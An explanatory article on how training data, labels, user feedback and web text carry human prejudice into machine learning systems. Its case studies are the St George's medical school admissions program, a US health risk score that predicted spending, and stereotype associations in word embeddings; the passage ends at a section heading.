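# How human-provided data, corrections and examples introduce assumptions and stereotypes into machine learning systems

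## How people's choices reach a model

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a program that scores loan applicants, engineers gather past cases with their answers, and a training procedure searches for a rule that reproduces those answers. That rule is the model. People write the texts, take the photographs and make the decisions that go into the training data, so a model can learn their assumptions about one another along with the task. In the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan count a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum among the early studies of the problem, and say that papers on group disparities in classification began to appear regularly in 2008.

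Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, object that engineers often blame such problems on "biased data", a phrase that treats data as a finished object, separate from the process that produced it. They imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. Her colleague's model, trained on people's ratings of earlier job applicants, ranks women low. He also adds records of more women, but nothing changes. More data helped the medical model because it had been trained on too few women, but the hiring model's problem was unfair ratings, and the new records contained ratings of the same kind.

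### Learning as the reduction of average error

Supervised learning, the standard form, starts from something like a table. Each row is an example. Most columns describe it (a borrower's income, debts and occupation, say) and one column holds the label, the answer attached to the example, such as whether the borrower repaid. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its weights. The training program computes the formula's answer for some examples, compares it with the labels, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. It does this over and over. What it drives down is an average:

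average error = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here n is the number of examples, x is an example's description, y is its label, f(x) is the model's answer, and the loss is a penalty for a wrong answer. Engineers hold back some examples as test data and report the model's error on them.

In the basic version of this formula, every row counts the same, so a group with nine times as many rows has nine times as much influence on the weights. The value y is whatever label somebody entered, and the calculation includes no check for whether that label is unjust. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that a learning algorithm has no general way to distinguish knowledge, such as the link between smoking and cancer, from stereotypes, such as the link between girls and pink, because the difference depends on social norms and moral judgement.

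A learned rule isn't necessarily worse than the person it replaces. A 2002 study cited in the same source found that automated loan underwriting was more accurate than human underwriting and less racially disparate.

### What people supply, and when

Somebody first has to choose the target, the quantity that the model will predict. An employer wants "good" employees, but no database records that quality directly. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the employer must define "good" as a specific measurable property, that reasonable people will disagree about which property to use, and that each definition can affect protected groups differently. Whatever the employer picks is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the quality it wants. Review scores reflect managers' prejudices, and sales figures may reflect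 those of customers.

Next, people collect examples, and the sample can be skewed, with some groups far more common in the training data than among the people the system serves. Boston's Street Bump project, for example, gathered data on potholes from residents' smartphones, so it got more data from wealthier districts, where more people owned one. Text is also skewed because people write about what they find worth mentioning. *Data Bias and Fair ML*, a university lecture by Hoiem, shows word counts from a large collection of web text in which "murdered" occurs about 2.8 million times and "blinked" about 390,000. People know from experience that blinking is more common than murder, but a program that learns only from such text lacks that experience.

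Some labels are the opinions of annotators, people whom a developer pays or asks to label or rate examples. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention systems that learned to rank physical attractiveness from human ratings, and all of these systems showed a preference for lighter skin. Instruments and other algorithms can also produce labels. The health-data guidance *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* warns that every type of label can be biased; for example, an instrument may work less well on some groups.

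In other cases the labels are selective, meaning that the outcome is known only for people whom someone earlier chose to examine, release or accept. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a court, which finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge released the defendant. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), D'Amour recalls meeting the problem while advising a company that made small loans. If a loan officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the company could check whether the borrower had repaid. It had no repayment record for applicants whom the model would have approved but an officer had refused.

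A model that seems to estimate P(Y=1 | X), the chance of an outcome given what the records contain, actually estimates P(Y=1 | X, D=1), where D=1 marks the cases that a human decision selected (De-Arteaga and colleagues, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, 2018). The resulting uncertainty can be large. D'Amour shows that, for a model compared with one set of past decisions, the gap between the best and worst cases consistent with the data is proportional to the share of people whom the model would accept but the humans refused. If the decision-makers were prejudiced, these are the people whose outcomes it is most important to know.

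People's choices enter a chatbot at more points. A chatbot is built on a language model, which predicts text. The first and largest stage of its training, pretraining, applies the same process of reducing error to an enormous body of general text, and the label for each passage is the text that came next. Everyone whose writing is in the collection has therefore acted as an annotator without knowing it. Pretraining produces a base model, and post-training then shapes that model's behaviour with example answers, many of which people write, and with ratings. Records of which answers raters preferred are called preference data, and developers often train another model on them to score answers in the raters' place.

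OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources of information: the public internet, material from partner organisations, and what users, human trainers and researchers provide. Developers now add synthetic data generated by other models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the model's June 2026 documentation, lists synthetic data alongside internet text and other datasets. Such data can indirectly carry people's assumptions, because the models that produced it learned from people.

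People continue to supply data after a system is released. Users correct it by clicking, or by pressing a thumb up or down, and some developers train on the record of these responses. Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for arrest records much more often than searches for white-sounding names did. One possible explanation, according to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, is that users clicked more on advertisements that fitted the stereotype, and the advertising system was designed to maximize clicks. Users also put examples in prompts, the text they type to a chatbot. These examples don't change the model's weights, but the answer tends to follow them. If a manager pastes in five old shortlists and asks for a sixth, the new one will tend to repeat any slant in the old ones.

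### When most examples come from one group

Hardt (2014), in *How big data is unfair*, describes a social network that tries to separate real user names from fake ones. Among white Americans many people share a name, and a name that nobody else has may well be fake. In some other ethnic groups names vary so much that real ones are often unique. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network trains on 900 profiles from group A and 100 from group B:

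| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Name shared with others | 450 real | 50 fake |
| Name unique | 450 fake | 50 real |

The model's only input is whether a name is shared. Accepting shared names gives 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, accepting unique names gives 900, and accepting everybody or nobody gives 500. Training therefore produces a model that accepts shared names. Its average error is 10%, but all the errors fall in group B, where it is wrong about everyone and a coin toss would be wrong about half the time.

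Adding profiles from group B leaves B's error at 100% until B has as many profiles as A, because the model keeps the same rule. Beyond that point the rule flips and the model fails on group A instead. With equal numbers, every available rule is wrong half the time, which at least makes the conflict visible. The imaginary heart-attack model could improve with more data because it could represent the signs of a heart attack in both women and men, whereas this model has a single cue and can learn only one rule.

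Telling the model which group each person belongs to only partly solves the problem. If the model just adds up points for each column, its best option is to apply the cue to A and accept everyone in B, which leaves an error of 5% on average and 50% in B. To do better, it needs a term that combines cue and group, which in effect gives each group its own rule. Hardt sees several obstacles: acting on a protected characteristic may itself be objectionable, minorities overlap and have unclear boundaries, and a combination of two simple rules is generally much harder to compute than either alone.

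Real cues rarely reverse so neatly, but a model can fail a minority even when they don't. A slide in the blog post *Why might machine learning be unfair* (2016) shows loan applicants from a minority that is more creditworthy than the majority but has lower scores on the SAT, a US college admission test. The best single dividing line refuses credit to every minority applicant. Reporting error rates by group would expose the failure in both cases, if someone has recorded the groups.

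### When the past decision is the label

In the second invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, with test scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The test measures ability perfectly, so the groups are equally able. Past selectors accepted everyone in group A who scored above 50, but only those in group B who scored above 70, so they accepted 50% of A and 30% of B. A model that learns from scores, groups and past decisions can learn this rule exactly, including the 20-point penalty for group B.

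The model makes no errors on held-out past decisions. A fair model with a cut-off of 50 for everybody would differ from the records on 200 of the 2,000 people, so an engineer who compared the two on test data would reject the fair one. Barocas (2019) makes the same point in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, writing that models trained on tainted examples seem to perform well by standard methods of evaluation. Training on more decisions by the same selectors would only make the model reproduce those decisions more exactly.

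Deleting the group column does not remove the bias if other columns still indicate group. Suppose that 90% of group A lives in the north of the city and 90% of group B in the south, at every level of ability, and that the table still contains postcodes. Among people who scored between 50 and 70, the selectors had accepted 180 of 200 northerners and 20 of 200 southerners. The model therefore reduces its error by setting the cut-off at 50 in the north and 70 in the south.

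| What the model sees | Accepts from A | Accepts from B | Disagrees with past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and group | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| Score and postcode | 48% | 32% | 2% |
| Score alone | 30–50% | same as A | 10% |

The deletion leaves four fifths of the gap. The gap disappears only when the postcode is also removed, and the measured error then rises to 10%, even though the model has lost no information about ability.

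Postcode was easy to drop in this example because it was useful only as a proxy for group membership, but real proxies can also be useful predictors. The company Evolv found that distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors of how soon an employee would leave, but dropped it because residential segregation ties distance to race. Barocas and Selbst, who report the case, say other companies kept it, and they see no obvious way to decide how strong a link with a group is too strong. A model can also combine several columns that look harmless individually into a proxy, though how well this works has to be measured. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* reports that names and geography helped to infer race in its health data, but further electronic health records added little, and the inference remained noisy.

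The example also stipulated equal ability, which nobody can do with real records. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* states that purely observational data cannot show whether a gap between groups comes from biased labels or from a real difference. Telling these apart requires other evidence, such as a planned experiment or an alternative measure of the same outcome.

A model may produce a stronger group pattern than the one in its training data, which is called bias amplification. If 70% of the florists in a set of photographs are women, a model that is uncertain and always gives the most likely answer will label 100% of florists as women. Zhao and colleagues, in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), measure amplification by comparing a group's share of an activity in the training labels with its share in the model's predictions. In the florist example, the amplification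 is 100 − 70 = 30 percentage points. Hall and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), planted artificial biases in a simple image task and found amplification mainly where the group was easier to recognise than the thing the model had to classify. The measure is limited because it uses the training data as its baseline, so a model that exactly reproduced the choices of the people who selected the data would score zero.

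### Locating the fault, and naming the harm

Suresh and Guttag sort seven sources of harm by the stage at which they arise, which is mainly useful for matching a repair to a fault. The social network had both representation bias (too few rows from a group) and aggregation bias (one rule for groups that need different ones). The selectors' records suffer from measurement bias, meaning that the label reflects the intended quantity differently in different groups. Collecting more rows changes the sampling but not the labelling, so anyone who relies on it is assuming that the labels are acceptable. Historical bias would remain even with perfect sampling and measurement, because the data would accurately describe an unjust world. The remaining three sources arise later, in the choice of what training optimises, in test data that don't resemble the eventual users, and in uses for which nobody designed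 the system.

"Bias" in this vocabulary means a source of harm. Statisticians use the word for an estimate that misses the true value on average. A delivery service that always predicts arrivals a few hours too early has this statistical bias but does not wrong any group. A system can also cause harm without statistical bias. A 2016 investigation found that in many US cities white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon replied that it had based its decision on efficiency and cost, and that race was not an explicit factor. That may be true, and every estimate behind the decision may have been accurate. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan would still ask whether the disparity is justified and whether it is harmful, and their answer draws on the history of segregation. They note that there would have been no similar outcry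 if the system had favoured postcodes ending in an odd digit.

The harm takes more than one form. Researchers call it allocative harm when a system withholds a loan, a job or a delivery service from members of a group. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group or repeats a stereotype, a trait attributed to a person because of the group they belong to. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives the example of an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) calls it quality-of-service harm when a service works worse for one group, as the social network did.

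*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes that demeaning portrayals often contribute to unequal treatment and can do harm even without it. They are also harder to measure, because a changed belief about a group, unlike a refused loan, usually leaves no record. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) try to make the problem more manageable by separating what a system's output does, such as stereotyping a group, from the effect this has in the world. Researchers can count stereotyping sentences in a sample of output, but they have to study readers to find out how those sentences affected them.

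## Past admissions decisions and hospital spending used as the right answer

Something similar to the invented example, in which selectors held one group to a higher cut-off, happened at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of its admissions assessors, began writing a program to carry out the first round of selection. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the assessors rejected three quarters of applicants in that round, on the written form alone, while about 70% of those who reached an interview got an offer. Franglen wanted to save the assessors time and hoped a program would remove inconsistencies in how they worked.

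Franglen fitted his scoring formula to past decisions by hand, without a training procedure to search for the weights. He studied how the staff made their choices and wrote rules to imitate them. According to *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), he then modified the program until its results matched the selection panel's gradings. This is roughly what training does automatically, with the panel's judgement as the label.

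In 1979 the school had both the program and the assessors grade the applicants. IEEE Spectrum reports that they agreed 90 to 95% of the time, whereas Lowry and Macpherson give 90–95% as a correlation. These are different statistics, since a program's scores can correlate closely with a panel's even if the two reach different decisions on many borderline applicants. The school's administrators took the result as proof that the program could replace the assessors, and by 1982 it did all the initial screening.

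### What the formula did with names and sex

The national application form did not ask about race, so the program sorted applicants into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian" by surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost an average of three points because of their sex.

IEEE Spectrum describes these penalties as deductions, but lower scores were apparently better. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, recalls an exchange in November 1986 with William Evans, a junior administrator who was entering applications. Collier asked him to change the details of one applicant. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference equals the two penalties added together.

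This test isolated the effects of race and sex unusually well, because nothing else about the applicant changed. Nobody could have run it on the human panel, because its members could not reread a form as though they had never seen it.

Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program and saw nothing wrong with it before the school formally adopted it. Evans raised concerns in 1984, and his line manager told him to keep the matter confidential. When staff later questioned the use of names and birthplaces, Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would have only a marginal effect.

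Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated racial discrimination. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. It published its report on 25 February 1988, and four days later a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven, as Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

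The 60 applicants were only 3% of the total, but the school interviewed about a quarter of applicants, or some 500 people. The penalties may therefore have changed who received about one in eight interviews. If the 60 had been interviewed and had done as well as other interviewees, about 40 of them would have received offers each year.

The Commission chose not to serve a formal non-discrimination notice. The school revised its procedures, tried to trace people who might have suffered, and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. The Commission's main criticism of the staff was that many did not know what the program contained, and that those who did failed to report the bias. It also recommended adding a question about racial origin to the application form. Without one, nobody could compare the share of minority applicants with the share of minority students.

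Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new bias and only reflected the bias already in the admissions system. They also point out that 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, so St George's may have been fairer than some nearby schools. Its prejudice could be proved because someone had written it into the program as a number of points.

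As with the invented selectors, comparing the program with past decisions would have made a fairer version look less accurate. If Franglen had removed the penalties and kept the number of interviews the same, the 60 applicants would have gained interviews and 60 others would have lost them. Up to 120 of 2,000 decisions would have changed, so agreement with the panel could have fallen by up to six percentage points.

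### A risk score that predicted spending

A label can mislead even when nobody has recorded a prejudiced judgement. US health systems run care management programs, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial risk scores to decide who should get one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these products. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

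Outside researchers can seldom see how a commercial product works, but this team had the score's inputs, label and results, along with later medical records for the same patients. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The score used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but excluded race. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

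The team compared Black and white patients whom the score rated alike. If R is the risk score and Y is an outcome, the score is unbiased in this sense when

E[Y | R, white] = E[Y | R, Black]

which means that patients with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their race. The verdict depends on what Y stands for. When Y was medical spending in the following year, the groups were nearly equal: at the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. When Y was the number of active chronic conditions, they were far apart. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

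A count of conditions is itself a proxy because it includes only diagnosed illnesses, so Obermeyer and colleagues also looked at laboratory results and vital signs. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, so differences in diagnosis are unlikely to explain the gap.

The label explains this result, because the score predicted total medical spending. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The paper discusses possible reasons, such as difficulty with transport or time off work, doctors' prejudices, and distrust of the health system, but does not measure how much each contributes.

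### What changing the target did

According to the paper's abstract, correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation that compared a white patient just above the 97th percentile with a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient was sicker. The swaps continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill. No hospital could select patients this way, because the procedure uses both race and illnesses that were recorded during the year the score was supposed to predict. The figure shows how large the gap was, but it is a poor guide to what a replacement score would achieve.

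Obermeyer and colleagues came closer to answering that in a second experiment. They trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. "Avoidable" costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
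|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models did best on the label it was trained on and reasonably well on the other two. The racial make-up of the selected group varied much more, with nearly twice as many Black patients under the illness label as under total cost. The illness model is less useful to anyone who cares mainly about spending, because the patients it selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

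The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered about 3.7 million people, and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers then worked with the company on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With the same inputs and training process, the new label reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a trial, and in 2019 the researchers still hoped the improved version would be released.

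### The defence that the prediction was accurate

The product was Impact Pro, sold by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. In a statement reported by Government Technology, UnitedHealth said the researchers had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." That is correct, and the finding that patients with equal scores had equal spending supports it. St George's could have made a similar claim about its program, which predicted the panel's decisions well.

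But accuracy of this kind can't show that a system treats groups fairly, because the people who measure it use the same flawed target. A simplified example with partly invented numbers makes this clear. Suppose that each chronic condition adds $2,000 to a patient's yearly cost, and that Black patients receive $1,800 less care at every level of illness:

cost = $2,000 × number of conditions − $1,800 if the patient is Black

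A white patient with 4 conditions costs $8,000, while Black patients who cost the same have an average of 4.9 conditions. A model that predicted cost perfectly would give both the same score and the same priority, even though the Black patient is considerably sicker. Better data or a more powerful model couldn't close this gap, since the cost predictions would already be perfect. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, accurate prediction of cost "necessarily means being racially biased on health".

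The defence is stronger if the user wants to predict cost. An insurer that uses the score to plan next year's budget has little reason to predict illness instead. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable, because care management exists partly to save money. Yet these programs save money mainly by preventing medical crises, while spending on primary care and home help goes up. A health system that wants to save money therefore has a reason to predict avoidable costs rather than total cost. In the experiment, this label, which is still financial, raised the share of Black patients from 14.1% to 21.0%.

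Optum also called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, because the score was only one of several things users should consider, above all the doctor's expertise. The hospital's records show, however, that doctors corrected little of the bias, if any. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the program, compared with 18.3% if patients had been picked at random within each band of scores and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health in each band had been picked. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the doctors' choices and random ones.

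New York's financial and health regulators rejected the company's position. They wrote that the results were unlawful in the state "whether intentional or not" and told the company to show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it, according to FOX 5 New York's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The letter was a demand, not a court ruling. In the St George's case, by contrast, the Commission formally found discrimination, and the program's close match with the panel's decisions did not excuse it.

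The two systems needed different repairs. The St George's formula contained explicit penalties, so deleting name, birthplace and sex would have removed those penalties, at least until somebody refitted the formula and other columns stood in for the deleted ones. The health score already excluded race, but that had achieved little. Replacing spending as the label was practical because the hospital had health records for patients in and out of the program. A medical school that wanted to predict students' later performance would have results only for those it had admitted, which is known as the selective-labels problem.

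In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, written evidence to the US Senate, Obermeyer (2024) proposed that developers should not be able to claim that a product predicts "health needs" if it predicts cost, and that buyers should check its accuracy on the stated target, both overall and for protected groups. The label matters as much as the check, because Impact Pro would have passed a test of cost prediction by race. With an accurate label, a hospital would at least have known that it was buying a forecast of spending.

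### Whether risk scores still predict cost

Risk-scoring algorithms are still commonly trained to predict cost. In 2020 Milliman, an actuarial firm that makes risk scores, wrote that most of these algorithms were designed to predict costs rather than the burden of illness, and that the two do not always match. In 2024 Obermeyer told the Senate that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today".

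Milliman's evaluation of its latest models, *Unlock superior population health insights* (2026), still measures how well they predict annual spending. For one commercial model, the R-squared, the share of the variation in spending that the model accounts for, rose from 47% to 70%. The evaluation now also covers emergency visits and hospital stays. Better prediction of these outcomes does not by itself show whether equally sick patients from different groups get equal scores.

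In April 2026, Bacaj wrote in *Finding the Right Five Percent* that population health programs still rely on blunt tools, many of which emphasise how much care people have used in the past. Bacaj is an executive at a company that sells care management, and so has an interest in describing existing tools as inadequate. Using past care as an input is also different from training a tool to predict future cost, though both can make a patient who gets too little care look healthy.

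*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) reanalyzes the Obermeyer case and argues that the choice of inputs matters more when the label is biased. For example, a record of past specialist visits might help a model predict spending partly because it indicates who has easy access to specialists. Adding that record would then make the model more accurate at predicting spending but worse at selecting patients.

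*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) describes a way to catch a bad label early by comparing possible targets on a small sample. Its test compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions in 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. The method could identify the least biased of these targets, but it can only compare targets that have been recorded.

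The California Department of Health Care Services' *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2025) states that most traditional risk models often focus on prior cost and use of services. It describes the most detailed public alternative, a score the department built for Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance for people with low incomes, from the records of more than 15 million people. The score's ten models, five for adults and five for children, predict harmful health events, social problems such as unstable housing, and underuse of care, meaning that someone with a known health risk is likely to go without recommended treatment.

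Underuse of care was one of the main reasons for a high-risk rating, particularly among adults. A score that predicts spending would tend to give people who underuse care a low rank. Unlike Impact Pro, the Californian models include race among their inputs, and the department checks their performance by race, language, age and sex. The chosen version met its equity threshold in all but one subgroup of adults and one of children. It identified 23% of the adults who had one of the predicted outcomes within a year, and a little over half of the adults it rated high-risk had one.

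In July 2025 the department had not yet decided whether health plans would have to use the score, but its later *RSST Transparency Summary* describes statewide implementation as under way. The score's first version uses only insurance claims and eligibility records, with no clinical notes or test results, so an illness that no doctor has diagnosed or treated is still likely to be missing from its data.

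## Stereotypes learned from written text

At St George's, investigators could trace the assumption to a single column of data, the panel's gradings, and at the hospital to another, the year's spending. Programs that learn from ordinary writing have no such column, because they train on newspaper articles and web pages that nobody has labelled. Some of the most direct evidence of how a stereotype gets from text into a program comes from word embeddings, a technique of the 2010s simple enough that researchers could remove part of the text, train again and see what changed.

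### How a word becomes a list of numbers

A word embedding assigns each word a list of numbers, often 300 of them. GloVe, one of the best-known methods, begins by counting. A program passes over the text and records how often each word appears within a few words of every other word. "Nurse" might turn up near "hospital" 9,000 times and near "carburettor" twice. The program then gives every word a random list of numbers and keeps adjusting the lists until they roughly reproduce the counts:

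wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

Here Xᵢⱼ is the count for words i and j, wᵢ is the list for word i, and uⱼ is a second list that represents word j as a neighbour. The dot means the program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The terms b and c adjust for words that are common everywhere. Training shrinks the squared gap between the two sides, much as it shrinks a loan model's errors, but the label here is a count of what people wrote.

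A few hundred numbers per word are far too few to store every count separately, so words with similar neighbours end up with similar lists. "Doctor" and "physician" lie close together even if writers seldom use both in one sentence. Embeddings can learn stereotypes in the same indirect way. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention a nurse's sex when they find it surprising. Counting pairs alone would suggest that nurses are usually men. In the embedding, "nurse" still lies closer to the female words, because the other words that appear around it outweigh that one phrase.

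### Measuring an association

Researchers measure closeness with the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The association score of a word w compares its closeness to two sets of words, A and B:

score(w) = mean cosine with the words in A − mean cosine with the words in B

With invented numbers for two flowers and two insects, where A is "love" and "peace" and B is "filth" and "poison":

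| | love | peace | filth | poison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tulip | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20 |
| daisy | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10 |
| wasp | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 |
| locust | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05 |

The flowers average 0.15 and the insects average −0.10, a gap of 0.25. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.16, gives an effect size of about 1.6, where the largest possible value is 2.

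*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) presents a test for word embeddings modelled on the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words into pairs of categories. Most people sort faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words than when insects are. The researchers tested a ready-made GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text and found every association they looked for. The effect size was 1.50 for flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, 1.81 for men's names with career words and women's names with family words, and 1.24 for science words with male terms and arts words with female terms.

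In the embedding, European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with an effect size of 1.41. The team also tested names from a field experiment in which two economists sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés, identical except for the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer, and their names were also closer to pleasant words. The team had to drop some names from both sets because they were too rare in the web text.

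The test compares groups only with each other. In a similar result, young people's names scored as more pleasant than old people's, but *ML-EAT* (2024) examined each group separately and found that both sets of names were closer to the pleasant words than the unpleasant ones. The size of the effect is also doubtful. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof that the test systematically overestimates bias. The direction of the racial result is better supported. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) used larger word lists and again found European American names more pleasant, though it found no clear difference in pleasantness between men's and women's names.

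Analogies made these findings famous but are weaker evidence. To complete "man is to king as woman is to …", a program takes the list of numbers for "king", subtracts the list for "man", adds the list for "woman" and looks for the nearest word, which is "queen". In an embedding of Google News articles, the same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …" with "homemaker". Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 such word pairs for "she" and "he" and showed each to ten US crowd workers. At least half the workers judged each of 29 pairs stereotyped, including "sewing" for "she" and "carpentry" for "he".

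However, the usual procedure for completing analogies bars the program from answering with a word it was given, so it can't produce "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" even if the embedding is fair. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) accept that embeddings contain human biases but argue that the way researchers used analogies exaggerated some and perhaps hid others.

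### Tracing an association to particular articles

None of these results shows which writing produced an association. The obvious experiment is to delete one article, train again and compare:

an article's contribution = score with the article − score without it

Measuring each article's effect on the bias score by retraining without it would take 1.4 million rounds of training for a collection of 1.4 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) estimated the effect without retraining. Deleting an article lowers some of the counts of how often words appear near each other, and the program fits each word's list of numbers to that word's own row of counts. The researchers could therefore estimate how far the lists for the test words would move if everything else stayed fixed, and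 recalculate the score. They made this estimate with influence functions, a statistical tool for predicting how a fitted model changes when part of its data is removed.

In the original embedding, the effect size linking science with men and the arts with women was 1.14. To check their estimates, the team ranked the articles by estimated contribution, removed sets of 100 to 10,000, and trained five new embeddings without each set. They repeated the test with a smaller collection from Simple English Wikipedia, and with a harmless association between musical instruments and pleasantness. In all four combinations of collection and association, the estimates matched the measured scores almost perfectly, with an R-squared of at least 0.985.

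Removing sets of articles that the method selected changed the score significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with two of 36 for sets chosen at random, which is strong evidence of causation. Removing 1,000 New York Times articles, 0.07% of the total, reversed the association between science and men. The effect size in embeddings made with a different method, Google's word2vec, also fell from 1.35 to 0.11 when the 10,000 articles that contributed most were removed. Neither kind of embedding became noticeably worse at ordinary analogies.

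Most of the articles that strengthened the association between men and science described the work of male scientists and engineers. They included an obituary of the astronomer Kaj Aage Strand and a report headed "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", in which nearly all the new members were men. Articles that weakened the association included interviews with female scientists and several reports on oestrogen research, which presumably put words for women near words for science.

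An obituary like Strand's can be entirely accurate and express no opinion about women. The association comes from many such articles together, and so depends on who had scientific careers and whom the newspaper chose to write about. The program also registers only which words occur near each other, not what the sentences mean. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", an article about unequal pay and recognition, was the second most effective at weakening the association, while an events guide that mentioned a women's science group strengthened it.

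Some influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only related terms, so a search for suspicious word pairs would have missed them. In the Wikipedia collection, removing the ten articles identified by Brunet and colleagues' method reduced the score by 40%, compared with 4% for the ten identified by a simpler counting method.

The reversal is partly due to the fragility of the test. Many of the influential articles featured "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their sets, and a few articles can easily change how a model represents a rare word. The result therefore does not show that the newspaper's sexism is confined to 0.07% of its text. The team also did not trace the association between names and pleasantness, so the evidence of cause is much stronger for science and gender than for race.

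*A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) reports that researchers had adapted influence functions to larger models and to training in several stages. Other researchers inspect the text directly. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds mentions of demographic groups in Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages used for pretraining, and classifies how favourable the language is. The program can find hostile passages, but it would probably not flag an astronomer's obituary.

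### The objection that the text is accurate

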